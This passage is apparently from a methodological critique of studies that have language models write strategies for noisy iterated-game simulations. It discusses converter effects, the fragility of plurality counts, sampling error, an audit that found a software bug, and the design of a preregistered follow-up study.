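| Qwen3-Max, Default | 1 / 46 / 53 | 1 / 50 / 50 |
| Qwen3-Max, Refine | 12 / 44 / 44 | 12 / 48 / 40 |
| Kimi K2.5, Default | 2 / 49 / 49 | 2 / 52 / 47 |
| GLM-5.1, Prose | 21 / 37 / 42 | 21 / 41 / 38 |

(Each cell gives the Aggressive, Cooperative and Neutral shares, rounded.)

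Four of the five changes went from Neutral to Cooperative, which raised the number of Cooperative pluralities from 6 to 9.

The preregistered plan was to check that shares stayed within 2.2 points, the standard error of one share. The largest change was 5.6 points, so the check failed. But the threshold was too strict, because the difference between two shares near one half has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Nearly half of such shares would have moved by more than 2.2 points even if the converter had not changed. Zúñiga Bolívar's discussion of the results uses the larger error.

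The check was also too small to rule out a large effect from the converter. If changing the converter for 8 strategies moves a share by 2 points, which is too little to notice in 500 runs, changing it for all 75 might move the share by nearly 20. The check didn't include noise, so it provides no evidence about whether noise sensitivity depends on the converter.

### Why the plurality counts are fragile

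Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the plurality count is sensitive to the converter, but the difference may be due only to chance variation between sets of runs. In a combination where Cooperative would win 46% of runs in the long run and Neutral 44%, Neutral would still win more runs than Cooperative in about a third of samples of 500.

Based on the published shares, rerunning the twelve Chinese combinations with exactly the same programs would change the plurality in about three of them on average, and in five or more about one time in eight. Five changes after a partial re-conversion are therefore weak evidence that the converter matters.

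Rerunning the simulations behind the Western count with the same programs would also change about three of the twelve pluralities and lower the count, on average, from 10 to between 8 and 9. A plurality count gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's one-point lead for Cooperative under Prose the same weight as GPT-5.4 Mini's 44-point lead under Refine, so small random shifts in the close cases can change the total a lot.

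The papers also differ on the number of Western Cooperative pluralities. The first version of the May study gave 9 of 12. The corrected version gives 10, because the combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Refine switched from Neutral to Cooperative when its full library was used. The August paper still uses the old count, so it describes the Chinese count of 9 after re-conversion as matching the Western one, but it is one lower than the corrected Western count.

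More runs did solve a different problem in the May study, which was sampling error. With 100 runs per condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Cooperative share under Default appeared to rise when noise was added. With 500, it fell by 6 points. If the true fall is 6 points, two samples of 100 runs would show a rise about one time in five, and two samples of 500 only about one time in forty. The library was complete and didn't change between the two analyses, so the apparent rise came from having too few runs.

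Two other combinations switched from Neutral to Cooperative when the runs increased to 500, but the count stayed at 9, so two must have switched the other way. The total can therefore stay the same whether several combinations change or none do.

More data can't correct a fault in the software either. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their own benchmark against transcripts of 1,855 games. A limit on answer length had made some models return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. These replacements invalidated the published profile of Kimi K2 and affected all four kinds of game. Running more games would have made the estimates more precise, but they would still have been based on moves the model never chose.

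They also found an error in their analysis of how wording affects bluffing, and fixing it reversed the earlier result. Rewording the prompt left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to between 65% and 67%.

### Should Zúñiga Bolívar have rerun Claude 3.5 Sonnet?

The May study says that only a matched rerun could settle whether Claude's noise sensitivity had improved. Zúñiga Bolívar chose not to rerun the older model, to keep the results from determining the analysis.

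Adding simulation runs after a non-significant result makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher tests for a difference that doesn't exist and, if the result isn't significant, doubles the data and tests again. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%, and further attempts raise it more. Retesting only the predictions that just missed also biases the overall record, since nobody retests the ones that succeeded.

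But the May study includes a way to avoid this danger. Zúñiga Bolívar had already seen the results when the incomplete Gemini libraries were discovered, so Zúñiga Bolívar registered the correction before generating new data. The same procedure would have worked for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, provided the new analysis left out the original 100 runs. A rerun could also have weakened the evidence for the prediction as easily as strengthened it, because the new estimate might have shown no improvement.

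Researchers normally repeat older experiments and add newer models. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* reran a 2024 simulation of agents sharing a common resource, largely reproduced its findings about model size, and added newer models.

A preregistered rerun would have been sound and worth doing, but it would have settled less than the May study suggests. It would have reduced the variation between runs, though the old strategies would still have come from one library per condition and a different converter.

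### A study that could answer the question

A decisive study would need both models to write several new libraries under each prompt style, with the same prompts and the same converter throughout. The analysis would treat each library as one observation, however many simulation runs use it.

The number of libraries needed depends on $\tau$. With 500 runs per library, an 80% chance of detecting a true 7-point gap, averaged over the three prompt styles, would require seven libraries per model for each combination of prompt and noise condition if $\tau$ is 5 points, or three if it is 2.5 points. Resampling the published strategies first would show which value of $\tau$ is closer.

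Seven libraries per combination would make 84 libraries, or 6,300 strategies. At the August study's average of just over 2 cents a strategy, these would cost about $140. Claude models may cost several times more, but the total would still be modest.

Researchers should also run each model's library of clean-game strategies with noise and its library of noise-aware strategies without it. This would separate the damage noise does to a fixed set of programs from the effect of the model rewriting them, which the current measure combines.

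The simulation should use the same random seeds for both models, so that moves misfire at the same points in both sets of matches and the same random numbers decide which players it copies and removes. This pairing cancels some of the variation between runs, but the benefit would be limited because the two populations develop differently once the same random number leads to different choices. Pairing also doesn't reduce the variation between libraries.

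Testing at one noise level isn't enough either. Two models' strategies might cooperate equally often at 5% noise but at very different rates at 10%, if one model's strategies stop cooperating between those levels. Playing every library at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% noise would show where each model's strategies stop cooperating, without requiring new strategies.

The researcher has to choose the main measure before seeing any results, because in the existing data the newer Claude looks better on the Cooperative share and the older one looks better on the Aggressive share. A good choice would be the percentage of moves in the final population that players intended as cooperation. It would count cooperation by Neutral players, and it wouldn't depend on whether a strategy labelled "Aggressive" is actually aggressive. It would also exclude defections caused by noise, which the simulation can identify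 because it generates each intended move before applying noise.

A second converter should translate some complete libraries, and these should be run both with and without noise. Anyone who repairs faulty programs by hand shouldn't know which model wrote them. The registration should include the rules for such repairs, the number of libraries, the smallest difference that would matter, and a commitment to publish whatever the result.

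The main obstacle may be access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic no longer offers the model, nobody else can collect new libraries from it, and resampling the published strategies would measure the uncertainty in the old figure but not reduce it. Today's models will present the same problem unless researchers collect several libraries from each one before its developer retires it.
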